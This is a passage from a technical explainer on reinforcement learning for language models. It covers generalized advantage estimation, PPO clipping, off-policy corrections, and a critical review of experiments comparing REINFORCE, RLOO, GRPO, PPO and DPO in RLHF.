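With a value network, a program can compare the predictions before and after each token. Let s_t be the prompt plus all tokens before token t, and R_t the reward at token t. The surprise at token t is

u_t = R_t + γ · V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

where V is zero after the last token. The discount γ is normally 1 in RLHF. A positive surprise means that the outlook improved when the policy chose this token. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, define the advantage of a token as its own surprise plus the later ones, with shrinking weights:

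A_t = u_t + γλ · u_{t+1} + (γλ)² · u_{t+2} + …

The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, the advantage is the token's own surprise. At λ = 1 and γ = 1, the intermediate value predictions cancel, so the advantage is the total reward that followed minus V(s_t).

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the policy answers with three tokens: "It's", "Sydney" and a full stop. The value network predicts 1.0 from the prompt alone, 1.2 after "It's" and −1.0 after "Sydney". The final score is −1.5, and the example leaves out the KL penalty.

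| Token | Prediction before it | Prediction or score after it | λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It's | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 | −2.34 | −2.5 |
| Sydney | 1.2 | −1.0 | −2.2 | −2.68 | −2.7 |
| Full stop | −1.0 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

REINFORCE with a baseline of 1.0 would give all three tokens −2.5. At λ = 0, nearly all of the negative advantage falls on "Sydney", the token where the answer went wrong. At λ = 1, "It's" gets almost as much as "Sydney" because the bad score came after it.

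That precision depends on the value network. Suppose it has not yet learned that "Sydney" is a mistake, and still predicts 1.2 after it. At λ = 0, the three advantages become 0.2, 0 and −2.7, so the update penalizes the full stop rather than "Sydney". At λ = 1, "Sydney" still gets −2.7, because its advantage depends on the actual score and not on the prediction made after it.

Lowering λ reduces the gradient's variance but introduces bias, making the gradient wrong on average unless the value network's predictions are accurate. With λ = 1, the gradient is right on average however bad the value network is. Schulman and colleagues consider bias the more serious problem because extra samples reduce variance but not bias.

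A lower λ reduces the noise from later tokens. If the value network is perfect and every surprise has variance v, the first token of a 500-token response has an advantage with variance 500v at λ = 1, about 10v at λ = 0.95 and v at λ = 0. Lambert gives 0.95 as a common default for language models. At that setting, a surprise 100 tokens later has a weight of only 0.6%, so in a long response the final score has almost no direct effect on the early tokens' advantages. These depend instead on the value network's predictions at the next few dozen tokens.

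### The probability ratio and clipping

PPO's second addition concerns what happens after the first update on a batch. The policy has then changed, and the responses come from an older version of it, π_old. This is the version that wrote the current batch, not the reference policy in the KL penalty. PPO tracks the change with a ratio for each token,

ρ_t = π(y_t|s_t) / π_old(y_t|s_t),

and maximises the average of

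min(ρ_t · A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_t).

clip() replaces a ratio outside the interval with the nearest endpoint, and ε is typically 0.2. The table shows how this affects a token that had a probability of 0.30 when the policy wrote the response.

| Current probability | Ratio | Objective if A = 0.5 | Effect of the gradient | Objective if A = −0.5 | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
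| 0.21 | 0.7 | 0.35 | Raises probability | −0.40 | None |
| 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.50 | Raises probability | −0.50 | Lowers probability |
| 0.39 | 1.3 | 0.60 | None | −0.65 | Lowers probability |

With an advantage of 0.5 and a ratio of 1.3, the unclipped term is 0.65 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.60. The minimum is the clipped term, which stays constant as the ratio grows, so the gradient is zero. With an advantage of −0.5 and a ratio of 0.7, the unclipped term is −0.35 and the clipped term is −0.40, so the minimum is again the clipped term and the gradient is zero. In both cases the policy has already moved far enough in the desired direction. If it has moved the wrong way, the minimum is the unclipped term, and the gradient pushes the policy back.

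Clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio further, but updates for other tokens can still move it outside the interval because all tokens share the same weights. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as an approximate trust region, a limit on how far each round of updates may move the policy. The older algorithm TRPO imposes such a limit with second-order calculations that take more compute.

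The same ε affects common and rare tokens differently. A token with a probability above 83% can't reach a ratio of 1.2, because its probability can't exceed 100%. A token with a probability of 0.1% reaches that ratio at 0.12%, and the objective then stops rewarding further increases. Lambert points out that this can keep a policy from learning rare but important tokens, such as a key step in a chain of reasoning. DAPO therefore sets a separate, higher upper limit.

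Protection against large policy changes was essential on simulated robot tasks. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues trained small networks on seven of these tasks and scaled the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2, and at best 0.74 with an automatically adjusted penalty on the KL divergence from the previous policy. With neither, it averaged −0.39, pulled down by a very negative score on one task.

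### How PPO reduces to REINFORCE

Set λ = 1 and γ = 1, and make only one update per batch. The policy in training is then the same one that wrote the responses, so every ratio equals 1 and clipping never acts. At that point the gradient of ρ_t is ∇log π(y_t|s_t), and the PPO gradient for a response becomes

Σ_t [(R_t + … + R_T) − V(s_t)] · ∇log π(y_t|s_t).

The prediction V(s_t) depends only on the prompt and earlier tokens, so subtracting it as a baseline does not change the expected gradient. Leaving out the rewards before token t does not change it either, just as with the per-token KL penalty. The expected gradient is therefore the same as that of REINFORCE with the shaped reward. If V made the same prediction b at every token and there were no KL penalty, the two gradients would match on every response, since the sum over tokens would be (r − b) · ∇log π(y|x).

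Ahmadian and colleagues call this reduced version the vanilla policy gradient. Lambert reports that PPO and GRPO runs on language models often make one update per batch, so clipping has no effect and only the KL penalty restrains the policy. Such a run differs from REINFORCE only in how it computes advantages.

### Which components mattered in tests on language models

Ahmadian and colleagues tested the additions separately by training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO on Anthropic's dialogue prompts.

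They first tried λ = 1, 0.95, 0.5 and 0. The reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell with each decrease, so the harm from lowering λ outweighed the benefit of less noise. They then removed clipping for both the policy and the value network. The reward did not fall and, if anything, rose slightly. Across all their models and datasets, PPO clipped less than 5% of the loss per batch on average. They also found that REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline did at least as well as the vanilla policy gradient with a learned baseline.

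Measurements on the Llama model support the explanation that a pretrained, instruction-tuned policy has few likely tokens to choose from at each step. The model's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, but after the first token of a response, the most likely token had about 60% of the probability, and the 16 most likely together had more than 90%.

The low rate of clipping fits the arithmetic above, since the ratio of a token that already has most of the probability can hardly exceed the upper limit. But the runs also made only two updates per batch, and clipping can act only at the second because every ratio is 1 at the first. If the 5% covers both updates, PPO clipped up to 10% of the loss at the second, and the share could be larger with four or 16 updates. The test shows that clipping is unnecessary when training is nearly on-policy, as it is with plain REINFORCE.

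The explanation is less convincing for λ. Even with only a few likely tokens at each step, the model can produce an enormous number of different responses, and their scores can vary widely. If the most likely token had a probability of 60% at every step, the most likely 60-token response would appear about once in 20 trillion samples. The fall in reward at low λ could equally come from an inaccurate value network, because an accurate one would add no bias at any λ. Ahmadian and colleagues did not test whether a better value network would change the result.

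Their responses were also short. Their RLOO policy, for example, averaged about 60 tokens per response on the dialogue task, while the policies in Hu and colleagues' chat experiment averaged more than 800. Longer responses add more noise at λ = 1 and make it harder to identify which part of the response accounts for the score.

Zheng and colleagues studied the parts of PPO and called policy constraints the key factor in effective training. This does not necessarily contradict the result on clipping, because Ahmadian and colleagues kept a KL penalty, which also constrains the policy.

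### Several updates from one batch

Reusing responses saves time because generating them can take over 100 times as long as an update, as it did in the set-up Ackermann and colleagues timed. Lambert describes one to four updates per batch as common. DAPO makes 16. Tülu 3 made four for its 8- and 70-billion-parameter models, but only one for its 405-billion-parameter model, to keep training stable.

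REINFORCE can fail badly here if developers simply repeat the update. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, trace the problem to responses with negative rewards. Suppose an older policy μ wrote the responses, and rewards are 1 or −1. Repeated REINFORCE updates then maximise

Σ_good μ(y) · log π(y) − Σ_bad μ(y) · log π(y).

The second sum has no lower limit, because log π(y) goes to minus infinity as the probability of a bad response goes to zero. The updates can therefore keep lowering the probability of a response that the policy would no longer generate, and damage the weights. This rarely happens with fresh samples, because a response with a tiny probability seldom appears in the batch.

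Baselines also stop being harmless. The proof that they leave the average gradient unchanged assumes that the current policy wrote the responses. If μ wrote them instead,

E_μ[b · ∇log π(y|x)] = −b · ∇KL(μ ‖ π),

which is zero only while the two policies are the same. Subtracting a positive baseline therefore drives the policy away from μ, and subtracting a negative one pulls it back. Le Roux and colleagues found that the choice of baseline was critical to performance in this setting, because it decides which responses count as good or bad.

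Weighting each response by π/μ is the exact correction, but it is impractical for long responses, so most methods limit the weights. The table compares the weight on ∇log π for a sample with an advantage of 1 or −1, when the current policy makes that sample either a tenth as likely or three times as likely as the older policy did.

| Method | Good sample, ratio 0.1 | Good sample, ratio 3 | Bad sample, ratio 0.1 | Bad sample, ratio 3 |
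|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Exact ratio | 0.1 | 3 | −0.1 | −3 |
| Ratio capped at 2 | 0.1 | 2 | −0.1 | −2 |
| PPO, ε = 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| CISPO, limits 0.8 and 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| TOPR | 1 | 1 | −0.1 | −1 |

Le Roux and colleagues propose TOPR, which computes the ratio for the whole response. It gives good responses full weight and weights bad ones by the ratio, capped at 1. The push against a bad response then fades as the policy stops producing it, while a good response that has become unlikely can still recover quickly.

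"Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE" trained Llama 3 8B on school mathematics problems, using responses from increasingly old versions of the model. Accuracy dropped substantially with uncorrected REINFORCE and stopped improving with PPO, whose gradient vanishes once the probability ratios pass the clipping limits. The paper's method, TOPR, kept improving accuracy without a KL penalty. The rewards came from a checker, but a learned reward model may give every response a negative score. TOPR would then first need a good baseline to separate good responses from bad.

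CISPO, which Lambert also describes, clips the ratio and treats it as a fixed weight, so every token contributes to the gradient. Le Roux and colleagues' argument implies that any lower limit above zero keeps reducing the probability of bad samples that the policy has already stopped producing, and they prove no bound on the damage in that case. CISPO's upper and lower limits are separate settings, so a developer can set the lower one to zero.

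Another option, GSPO (group sequence policy optimisation), computes one ratio per response and makes it less extreme by taking its nth root, where n is the number of tokens in the response. It then applies PPO's clipping to the result. In the earlier example of a 1,000-token response, the root reduces a ratio of 21,000 to 1.01. Lambert explains that single-token ratios can be erratic in long responses and in mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. The root no longer corrects exactly for stale samples, but every token in a response gets the same ratio and clipping, which suits a reward given for the whole response.

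Using a learned reward model is another reason to be cautious about reusing batches. The model's random scoring errors tend to cancel out over fresh responses, but several updates on one batch reinforce the same errors each time.

### Asynchronous generation and mismatched software

Stale responses can arise even when developers make only one update per batch. Many systems generate text on one group of processors and train on another so that neither has to wait, and the policy has already changed by the time the responses reach the training program. Lambert notes that this separation matters most for reasoning models, whose answers can exceed 10,000 tokens, because one slow answer could otherwise delay a whole batch.

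*LlamaRL* (2025), a system for large asynchronous runs, multiplies each token's gradient by its ratio and caps the ratio. Caps between 2 and 10 generally worked well and reduced much of the instability. Raising the cap reduces bias but adds noise.

Capping the ratio serves a different purpose from PPO's clipping. A token with a positive advantage may have a ratio of 1.5 only because the policy has changed since the response was generated. PPO would discard that token's gradient, whereas a cap of 2 keeps it and weights it correctly.

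Even perfectly fresh responses need some correction, because the software that generates text and the software that trains the model can assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens with the same weights. They differ in numerical precision, in how they divide the work among processors, and in their low-level code. Lambert describes a standard remedy called truncated importance sampling, which multiplies each token's gradient by

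min(π_train/π_sample, C).

Open Instruct, the library behind Tülu 3, uses C = 2. The differences matter more in long responses, where they accumulate over thousands of tokens. REINFORCE can use this correction without a value network or PPO's objective. In PPO, the careful approach is to calculate π_old with the training software, so that ρ_t measures only real changes in the policy, and to apply the truncated weight separately.

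### Long responses and better value networks

The case for keeping a value network is strongest when responses are long and a single step can decide the outcome. If a solution has 10,000 tokens and the error occurs at token 3,000, REINFORCE gives every token the same negative advantage. An accurate value network's predictions would drop sharply at the error and change little elsewhere.

Lambert says researchers have not yet established how best to train a value network from a language model, but he points to two methods from 2025. Value-Calibrated PPO trains the value network before reinforcement learning begins, so that the first updates don't rely on misleading advantage estimates. VAPO (value-based augmented PPO) sets λ according to response length and adopts several of DAPO's changes. Lambert considers it a sign that value networks are promising relative to GRPO.

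In a 1,000-token response, λ has to be about 0.9993 for the last temporal-difference error to get half its full weight in the first token's advantage estimate. With the usual λ of 0.95, that weight is practically zero. A single λ for all responses would therefore be either too low for long ones or too high to reduce noise much on short ones.

These methods target reasoning, where a checker decides whether the final answer is right. A value network for RLHF has the less certain task of predicting from half an essay how the reward model will score the whole, and an essay's quality seldom depends on a single token. If the reward model is biased towards length, an accurate value network will also reward the tokens that lead to longer text. RLHF for agents that use tools over many steps may benefit more, since one bad action can spoil everything after it.

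### Models in memory and responses per step

The table lists what each method needs for one batch of 512 prompts. The memory figures assume every model has 7 billion parameters. A frozen model takes two bytes per parameter. A model in training takes about 16 with a common configuration of the Adam optimiser, because it also has to store gradients, running averages and a more precise copy of the weights.

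| | PPO | RLOO, four responses per prompt | REINFORCE, one response per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models in training | Policy, value network | Policy | Policy |
| Frozen models | Reward model, reference policy | Reward model, reference policy | Reward model, reference policy |
| Memory for these models | 252 GB | 140 GB | 140 GB |
| Responses for 512 prompts | 512 | 2,048 | 512 |
| Usual updates per batch | 1–4 | 1 | 1 |

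The value network is one of four models but takes up 44% of PPO's memory, because training a model requires much more memory than running it. Developers can use a smaller value network to reduce this, but its predictions may be worse. The figures exclude the memory needed to generate text and to store the intermediate results of each update.

RLOO with four responses per prompt needs no more responses than PPO with one if the developer uses a quarter as many prompts. PPO can reuse each batch for several updates. With four updates per batch instead of one, it needs a quarter as many new responses for the same number of updates, although later updates on old responses usually improve the model less than updates on fresh ones.

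## Experiments that compare REINFORCE with PPO

Most of the direct evidence that REINFORCE does better than PPO with a learned reward comes from two experiments in 2024. Ahmadian and colleagues trained models of about 7 billion parameters on summarisation and dialogue, and Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a 70-billion-parameter assistant. REINFORCE outperformed PPO in both experiments, sometimes by a very large margin, but in both the REINFORCE and PPO runs differed in more than the algorithm.

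### Summaries and dialogue with 7-billion-parameter models

The summarisation data were Reddit posts with short summaries written by the posters, plus 93,000 human comparisons between summaries. The dialogue data were 112,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. Ahmadian and colleagues used Pythia-6.9B for both tasks and repeated the dialogue task with Llama-7B. They instruction-tuned each model first, then initialised both the reward model and the policy from the tuned model. For each combination of task and base model, every algorithm that needed a reward model used the same one.

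GPT-4 then judged each policy's answers to 1,000 test prompts against reference answers. The references were the original summaries for summarization and the responses annotators had preferred for dialogue. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each policy won, using its checkpoint with the highest reward model score.

| Method | Responses per prompt | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
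|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO | 2 | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | 1 | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 1 | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 1 | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | – | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

In the dialogue tests, GPT-4 could also answer "neither", so a win rate below 50% does not necessarily mean that the reference answer won more often.

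RLOO with four responses beat PPO by 10.3, 14.5 and 32.1 points. The vanilla policy gradient helps to explain these gains. It is PPO with λ = 1 and no clipping, so it uses its value network only as a baseline. The next table shows the change from PPO to RLOO in three steps.

| Change | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove clipping and set λ = 1 | +2.8 | +7.2 | +20.3 |
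| Replace the value network with a moving average, and treat the response as one action | +0.3 | +1.5 | +3.0 |
| Sample four responses and use the leave-one-out baseline | +7.2 | +5.8 | +8.8 |
| Total | +10.3 | +14.5 | +32.1 |

Only the second step removes the value network, and it produced the smallest gain. A developer could take the first step within PPO by changing two settings, λ and the clipping range. Most of the first step's gain probably came from λ, because the same researchers found that removing clipping made little difference while lowering λ reduced the reward. The third step requires more responses per prompt, which PPO could also use. The results are therefore much stronger evidence against PPO with its usual settings than against value networks.

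Some of the differences are also small compared with the noise. With 1,000 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about 2 points if the verdicts are independent. Single-sample REINFORCE's lead of 3.1 points over PPO on summaries could easily be chance, but its leads of 8.7 and 23.3 points on dialogue are too large for that. These standard errors account only for the choice of test prompts, not for variation between training runs. Ahmadian and colleagues report no repeated runs, but RLOO with two responses beat RLOO with four by 3.9 points on Pythia dialogue, which suggests that results vary by a few points from run to run.

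### PPO's sixteen-token answers

PPO's worst result, in the Llama dialogue test, came from a policy that wrote unusually short answers. They averaged 16.5 tokens, or about a dozen words, compared with 39.1 tokens for the vanilla policy gradient, 47.2 for single-sample REINFORCE, 60.6 for RLOO with four responses and 104.4 for DPO.

GPT-4 was instructed to judge dialogue only by which response was more helpful, and a response of a dozen words will seldom win on that criterion. For summaries, it was instructed to judge precision and concision, and there PPO trailed by much less. Ahmadian and colleagues also tested RAFT, which samples several responses and trains only on the best one. Across the seven Llama runs that trained on fresh responses (PPO, the vanilla policy gradient, REINFORCE, two of RLOO and two of RAFT), average length and win rate have a correlation of 0.99, and leaving PPO out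 hardly changes it. Better training may have led to fuller answers, and DPO's policy wrote the longest answers but did not win more often as a result. But this test cannot separate the effect of a better algorithm from the effect of longer answers.

Poor tuning is a more likely cause of PPO's result than a bias in the judge, which would not explain why PPO also had the lowest score from the reward model it was trained to satisfy. The researchers tried two learning rates for PPO and three for RLOO, and in every case chose the lowest, 10⁻⁶, so a lower rate might have been better. They used the same KL coefficient for all algorithms on each dataset, 0.03 for summaries and 0.10 for dialogue, although PPO is more sensitive to its settings. A fall in output length to 16 tokens would normally lead a developer to change the settings and start again.

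DPO, which needs no sampling during training, scored 1.1 and 6.6 points higher than single-sample REINFORCE in the two dialogue tests.

Ahmadian and colleagues state that they did not study over-optimisation or check GPT-4's verdicts against human ones. When they added random noise to the reward scores, RLOO lost much less reward than RAFT. They did not include PPO in that test. PPO's value network might handle noisy scores better than a leave-one-out baseline, because it averages over many past responses rather than a few.

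### NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter assistant

Wang and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions and human preferences. They ran REINFORCE with the leave-one-out baseline (RLOO). Their PPO run used the same prompts and the same reward model, which scored 94.1 on RewardBench.

PPO training ran for two rounds because a second round improved the results. The best checkpoint from the first round became both the starting policy and the reference policy for the second. The value network began each round as a copy of the reward model.

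| | PPO, round 1 | PPO, round 2 | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses per prompt | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Batch size | 128 | 256 | 64 |
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| KL coefficient β | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Step of the chosen checkpoint | 26 | 40 | 95 |

They tested the policies on three benchmarks. Arena Hard has 500 difficult requests, more than half of them about programming, and measures the win rate against an early version of GPT-4. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 simpler instructions and measures the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, corrected for answer length. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn conversations, graded from 1 to 10. Versions of GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers on all three benchmarks. The last column is the average length of the MT-Bench answers in characters.

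| Policy | Arena Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.7 | 38.1 | 8.22 | 1,729 |
| DPO, plain loss | 52.8 | 40.4 | 8.66 | 1,502 |
| DPO, margin loss | 52.6 | 41.1 | 8.58 | 1,497 |
| DPO, scaled loss | 52.9 | 41.0 | 8.74 | 1,515 |
| PPO | 58.6 | 43.8 | 8.74 | 1,843 |
| REINFORCE | 85.0 | 57.6 | 8.98 | 2,200 |

On Arena Hard, REINFORCE gained 29.3 points and PPO gained 2.9, a 26-point gap that chance in the choice of prompts cannot explain. PPO's 95% confidence interval, 55.7 to 61.1, overlaps the starting model's, so PPO may not have improved the model on this benchmark. REINFORCE's interval, 83.5 to 86.5, is above the scores of GPT-4o (79.3) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (79.2).

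The REINFORCE policy kept its other abilities. Its score went from 82.2 before training to 82.4 after on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 91.6 to 90.9 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On HumanEval, a small set of programming tasks, its score rose from 80.5 to 83.5, or about five more tasks solved. Wang and colleagues did not publish these figures for PPO, so the two algorithms cannot be compared on how well they preserve abilities.

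They also asked each policy how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", a question that many models of the time got wrong. The REINFORCE policy gave a longer answer, numbering the letters one by one, and correctly counted three, while the PPO and DPO policies answered two. This is weak evidence because it is only one question, but it shows that a longer answer can be more accurate.

### Possible causes of the gap

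Wang and colleagues suggest that the value network is the cause. Its predictions can be biased and unstable, whereas the average reward of the other responses to a prompt is an unbiased estimate of the policy's expected reward on that prompt. The experiment has no run that would test this hypothesis, such as REINFORCE with one response per prompt or PPO with four.

The set-up gives some reason to suspect the value network. It began as a copy of a reward model that had learned to score only complete responses, so its first predictions for partial responses may have been uninformative. It had 30 warm-up steps and then a few dozen updates in which to improve. Leave-one-out also removes the arbitrary offset in each prompt's scores exactly, while a value network has to predict that offset from the text of the prompt. If the value network was the problem, training it better might have closed much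 of the gap.

**Number of responses.** The batch sizes listed in Wang and colleagues' paper do not support its note on the reward curves, which gives REINFORCE four times as many responses per training step as PPO. If REINFORCE's batch size of 64 counts prompts, each step had 256 responses, twice as many as in PPO's first round and the same number as in its second. REINFORCE then used about 24,300 responses up to the chosen checkpoint, almost twice PPO's roughly 13,600. If the 64 counts responses, REINFORCE used only about 6,100, less than half of PPO's total. The sampling scheme could matter even if the total amount of data did not, because in the experiment with 7-billion-parameter models, switching to four responses per prompt and a leave-one-out baseline raised the win rate by 6 to 9 points.

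**Compute.** REINFORCE took 64 node-hours on eight-GPU nodes, while PPO took 50 despite its value network. REINFORCE's extra 28% of compute is unlikely to explain why its gain on Arena Hard was ten times as large, especially since PPO's score was not limited by ending training early. PPO's first round continued to step 57, but the researchers picked the checkpoint from step 26.

The objection about tuning is weaker here than for the smaller models. The researchers tried 75 combinations of settings for PPO (five learning rates, five KL coefficients and three batch sizes) and eight for REINFORCE. They searched more widely for PPO because they found it more sensitive. But the best batch size in PPO's second round, 256, was the largest they tried, so PPO could have benefited from larger batches.

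Choosing checkpoints by MT-Bench score inflates both algorithms' scores on that benchmark. The researchers saved PPO's policy every two steps and REINFORCE's every five, so PPO had more chances to score well by luck. The selection therefore cannot explain why REINFORCE did better.

REINFORCE lengthened the answers by 27% and PPO by 7%. Language models that act as judges tend to prefer longer answers, and these Arena Hard scores do not correct for length. AlpacaEval does, and REINFORCE still led PPO on it by 13.8 points, almost six times the standard error of the difference. Length could therefore explain part of the Arena Hard gap, but probably not REINFORCE's whole lead. Other style features, such as headings and lists, could still have influenced the judge on both benchmarks.

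Human votes suggest that style helped the REINFORCE policy, which NVIDIA released as *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct*. According to its model card, it ranked first on all three automatic benchmarks on 1 October 2024. On 24 October it ranked ninth on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers, and 26th after a statistical correction for style. The leaderboards covered different sets of models, so first and ninth place are not directly comparable, but the drop from ninth to 26th comes from the correction alone. The card has no votes for the PPO policy, so the gap between the two algorithms might be smaller in human votes than in GPT-4 Turbo's judgments, or it might be similar.

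When Wang and colleagues trained with PPO against an older reward model, which scored 88.8 on RewardBench, the policy scored only 49.3 on Arena Hard, below the starting model. With PPO, the better reward model raised the Arena Hard score by 9.3 points, and switching from PPO to their REINFORCE set-up raised it by almost three times as much.

### Other evidence with learned rewards

PPO's results depend heavily on its training setup. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) compares PPO with DPO rather than REINFORCE, but it also tests which training choices improve PPO. With small batches, plain PPO outperformed the instruction-tuned model on Anthropic's dialogue task and one set of programming problems, but did much worse than it on another set, APPS. Normalising the advantages, using large batches, and updating the reference policy as a moving average of the trained policy all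 improved the results. Large batches helped most, especially on programming problems, where tests can check the answers.

This is directly relevant to NVIDIA's run, in which PPO's batches had at most 256 responses. It is harder to apply to the smaller models, since the Llama dialogue run that produced the sixteen-token answers already had batches of 2,048, so its problem must have had another cause.

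One way to address doubts about tuning is to tune every algorithm thoroughly. *Back-to-Basics Revisited*, a 2024 workshop paper, set out to do this for sixteen algorithms, with large searches over their settings and several measures of quality. A 2025 benchmark compared seventeen algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs on the same Reddit summaries and Anthropic dialogues, using a reward model with 2 billion parameters and a rule-based reward. Its five consistently strong methods were REINFORCE, GRPO, DPO, a relative of DPO called IPO, and best-of-N sampling, but not PPO. This result supports the ranking from the two experiments of 2024, and careless tuning is less likely to explain it. It does not support a large advantage for REINFORCE over simpler methods, since best-of-N sampling, which does not train the policy, was also among the five.

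In the experiment on regret-robust training, described in the section on over-optimisation, GRPO's peak gold score was only slightly higher than PPO's. The chat experiment by Hu and colleagues offers no comparison with PPO because none of its four methods uses a value network.

More recent work with learned rewards has mostly dropped the value network and focuses on how to limit the updates. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes DPPO, which replaces PPO's clipping of probability ratios with a limit based on an estimate of how far the policy has moved. The paper compares DPPO with GRPO by training Gemma-2-9B-It and Qwen3-4B-Instruct on general requests and dialogues, with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. DPPO raised the reward score faster and further than GRPO for both models. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the Qwen policy trained with DPPO won 79.9%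 of comparisons, or 80.9% after correction for length, so long answers did not inflate its result.

This result and the earlier finding that clipping hardly matters in RLHF could both be true if clipping restrains the wrong tokens. The earlier result came from removing PPO's clipping when training was almost on-policy, and the newer one came from replacing it with a different limit. A higher score from the learned reward model may also mean that the policy exploits that model better, so the AlpacaEval result matters more than the reward curves.

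The name "RLOO" now refers to more than one algorithm. In the experiments of 2024, it meant REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* compares its method with "RLOO" in a standard RLHF set-up with two responses per prompt, but describes RLOO as PPO without a value network and with leave-one-out advantages. A result reported for RLOO may therefore come from a method that uses clipping and repeated updates or from one that uses neither.

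### Comparisons with verifiable rewards

When a checker provides the reward, methods without a value network have also matched PPO or beaten it, usually by a small margin. Hu and colleagues also ran PPO when they tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's use of Python on competition mathematics. The table gives average accuracy over 32 attempts per question.

| Competition | PPO | GRPO | REINFORCE++ with baseline |
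|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30.2 | 31.7 | 30.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 21.7 | 21.9 | 27.2 |
| HMMT 2024 | 18.4 | 17.7 | 19.0 |
| HMMT 2025 | 15.0 | 17.0 | 17.9 |
| CMIMC | 24.0 | 24.7 | 25.6 |
| Average | 21.9 | 22.6 | 24.1 |

REINFORCE++ beat PPO in all five competitions. About half of its total lead comes from AIME 2025, which has only 30 questions, and its lead in two of the others is less than one point. This version of REINFORCE++ keeps PPO's clipped objective, so the comparison is mainly between a value network and a group-mean baseline, and it provides little evidence about plain REINFORCE with one update per batch.

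A smaller test found practically no difference. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-3B for 250 steps on Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy made up 90% of the reward and correct format 10%. PPO reached 0.567 and GRPO 0.575, a gap of about nine correct answers in a thousand if both formatted their answers equally well. The researchers used PPO for their main experiments. VAPO, the value-network method from the previous section, is evidence that a value network can help.

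These results do not transfer directly to a learned reward. A checker's rewards have no arbitrary offset for a value network to predict, and the solutions are often much longer than chat answers. But the small gaps with checkers show that a working PPO set-up does not have to fall 20 or 30 points behind, so the largest gaps from 2024 look more like failures of particular runs than a general property of PPO.

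### What open models use for chat

Published recipes for general chat use different algorithms, but many now use REINFORCE or a related algorithm without a value network. NVIDIA used REINFORCE for its 70-billion-parameter model in October 2024. The technical reports on DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5, both from December 2024, describe GRPO with learned reward models. The last training stage of DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, also used GRPO.

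ByteDance still used PPO in its 2025 work on prompt selection. But in 2026, researchers who test a new method on learned rewards tend to compare it with GRPO or RLOO, and many no longer include PPO. The two papers on clipping, for example, compare their methods with GRPO or RLOO.

This preference is weak evidence about quality. GRPO became popular because it worked well with verifiable rewards, and a team that already uses it for mathematics and programming saves work by using it for chat as well. Leaving out the value network also saves a lot of memory. Developers could reasonably choose GRPO or RLOO for these reasons even if PPO gave slightly better answers.

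### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair test would start every run from the same policy, with the same reward model, prompts and form of KL penalty. It would then change one component at a time, as in these five runs:

| Run | Baseline | λ | Responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Value network | 0.95 | 4 |
| B | Value network | 1 | 4 |
| C | Leave-one-out | – | 4 |
| D | Value network | 1 | 1 |
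| E | Batch mean | – | 1 |

The difference between A and B would measure the effect of using the value network's predictions in place of the final score. B and C would compare the two baselines with the same number of responses per prompt, and D and E would compare them with one response each. Neither experiment from 2024 includes a run like B, which is the most important missing run because it gives PPO both λ = 1 and four responses.

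All runs should generate the same total number of responses, so runs that sample one response per prompt need four times as many prompts as runs that sample four. All runs should also make the same number of updates per batch. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* reports that GRPO's training collapsed for most Qwen2.5 models with eight or more passes over each batch, so a ranking found with one update per batch may not hold with eight. Matching the number of responses does not account for the compute used by the value network, but a second comparison at equal GPU-hours would.

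Each algorithm needs its own learning rate and KL coefficient, found with the same search budget. If the best value lies at the edge of the range, as the learning rate did for the 7-billion-parameter models and PPO's batch size did at NVIDIA, the search should extend past that edge. PPO's value network should warm up until its predictions on partial responses are useful, before the policy starts to change.

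The researchers should choose checkpoints with one set of prompts and report results on another. They should also publish plots of quality against the reward model's score and the KL divergence over the whole run, since one algorithm may reach a higher peak and then over-optimise sooner. Gao and colleagues warn against comparing optimisers only at equal KL divergence, which applies here.

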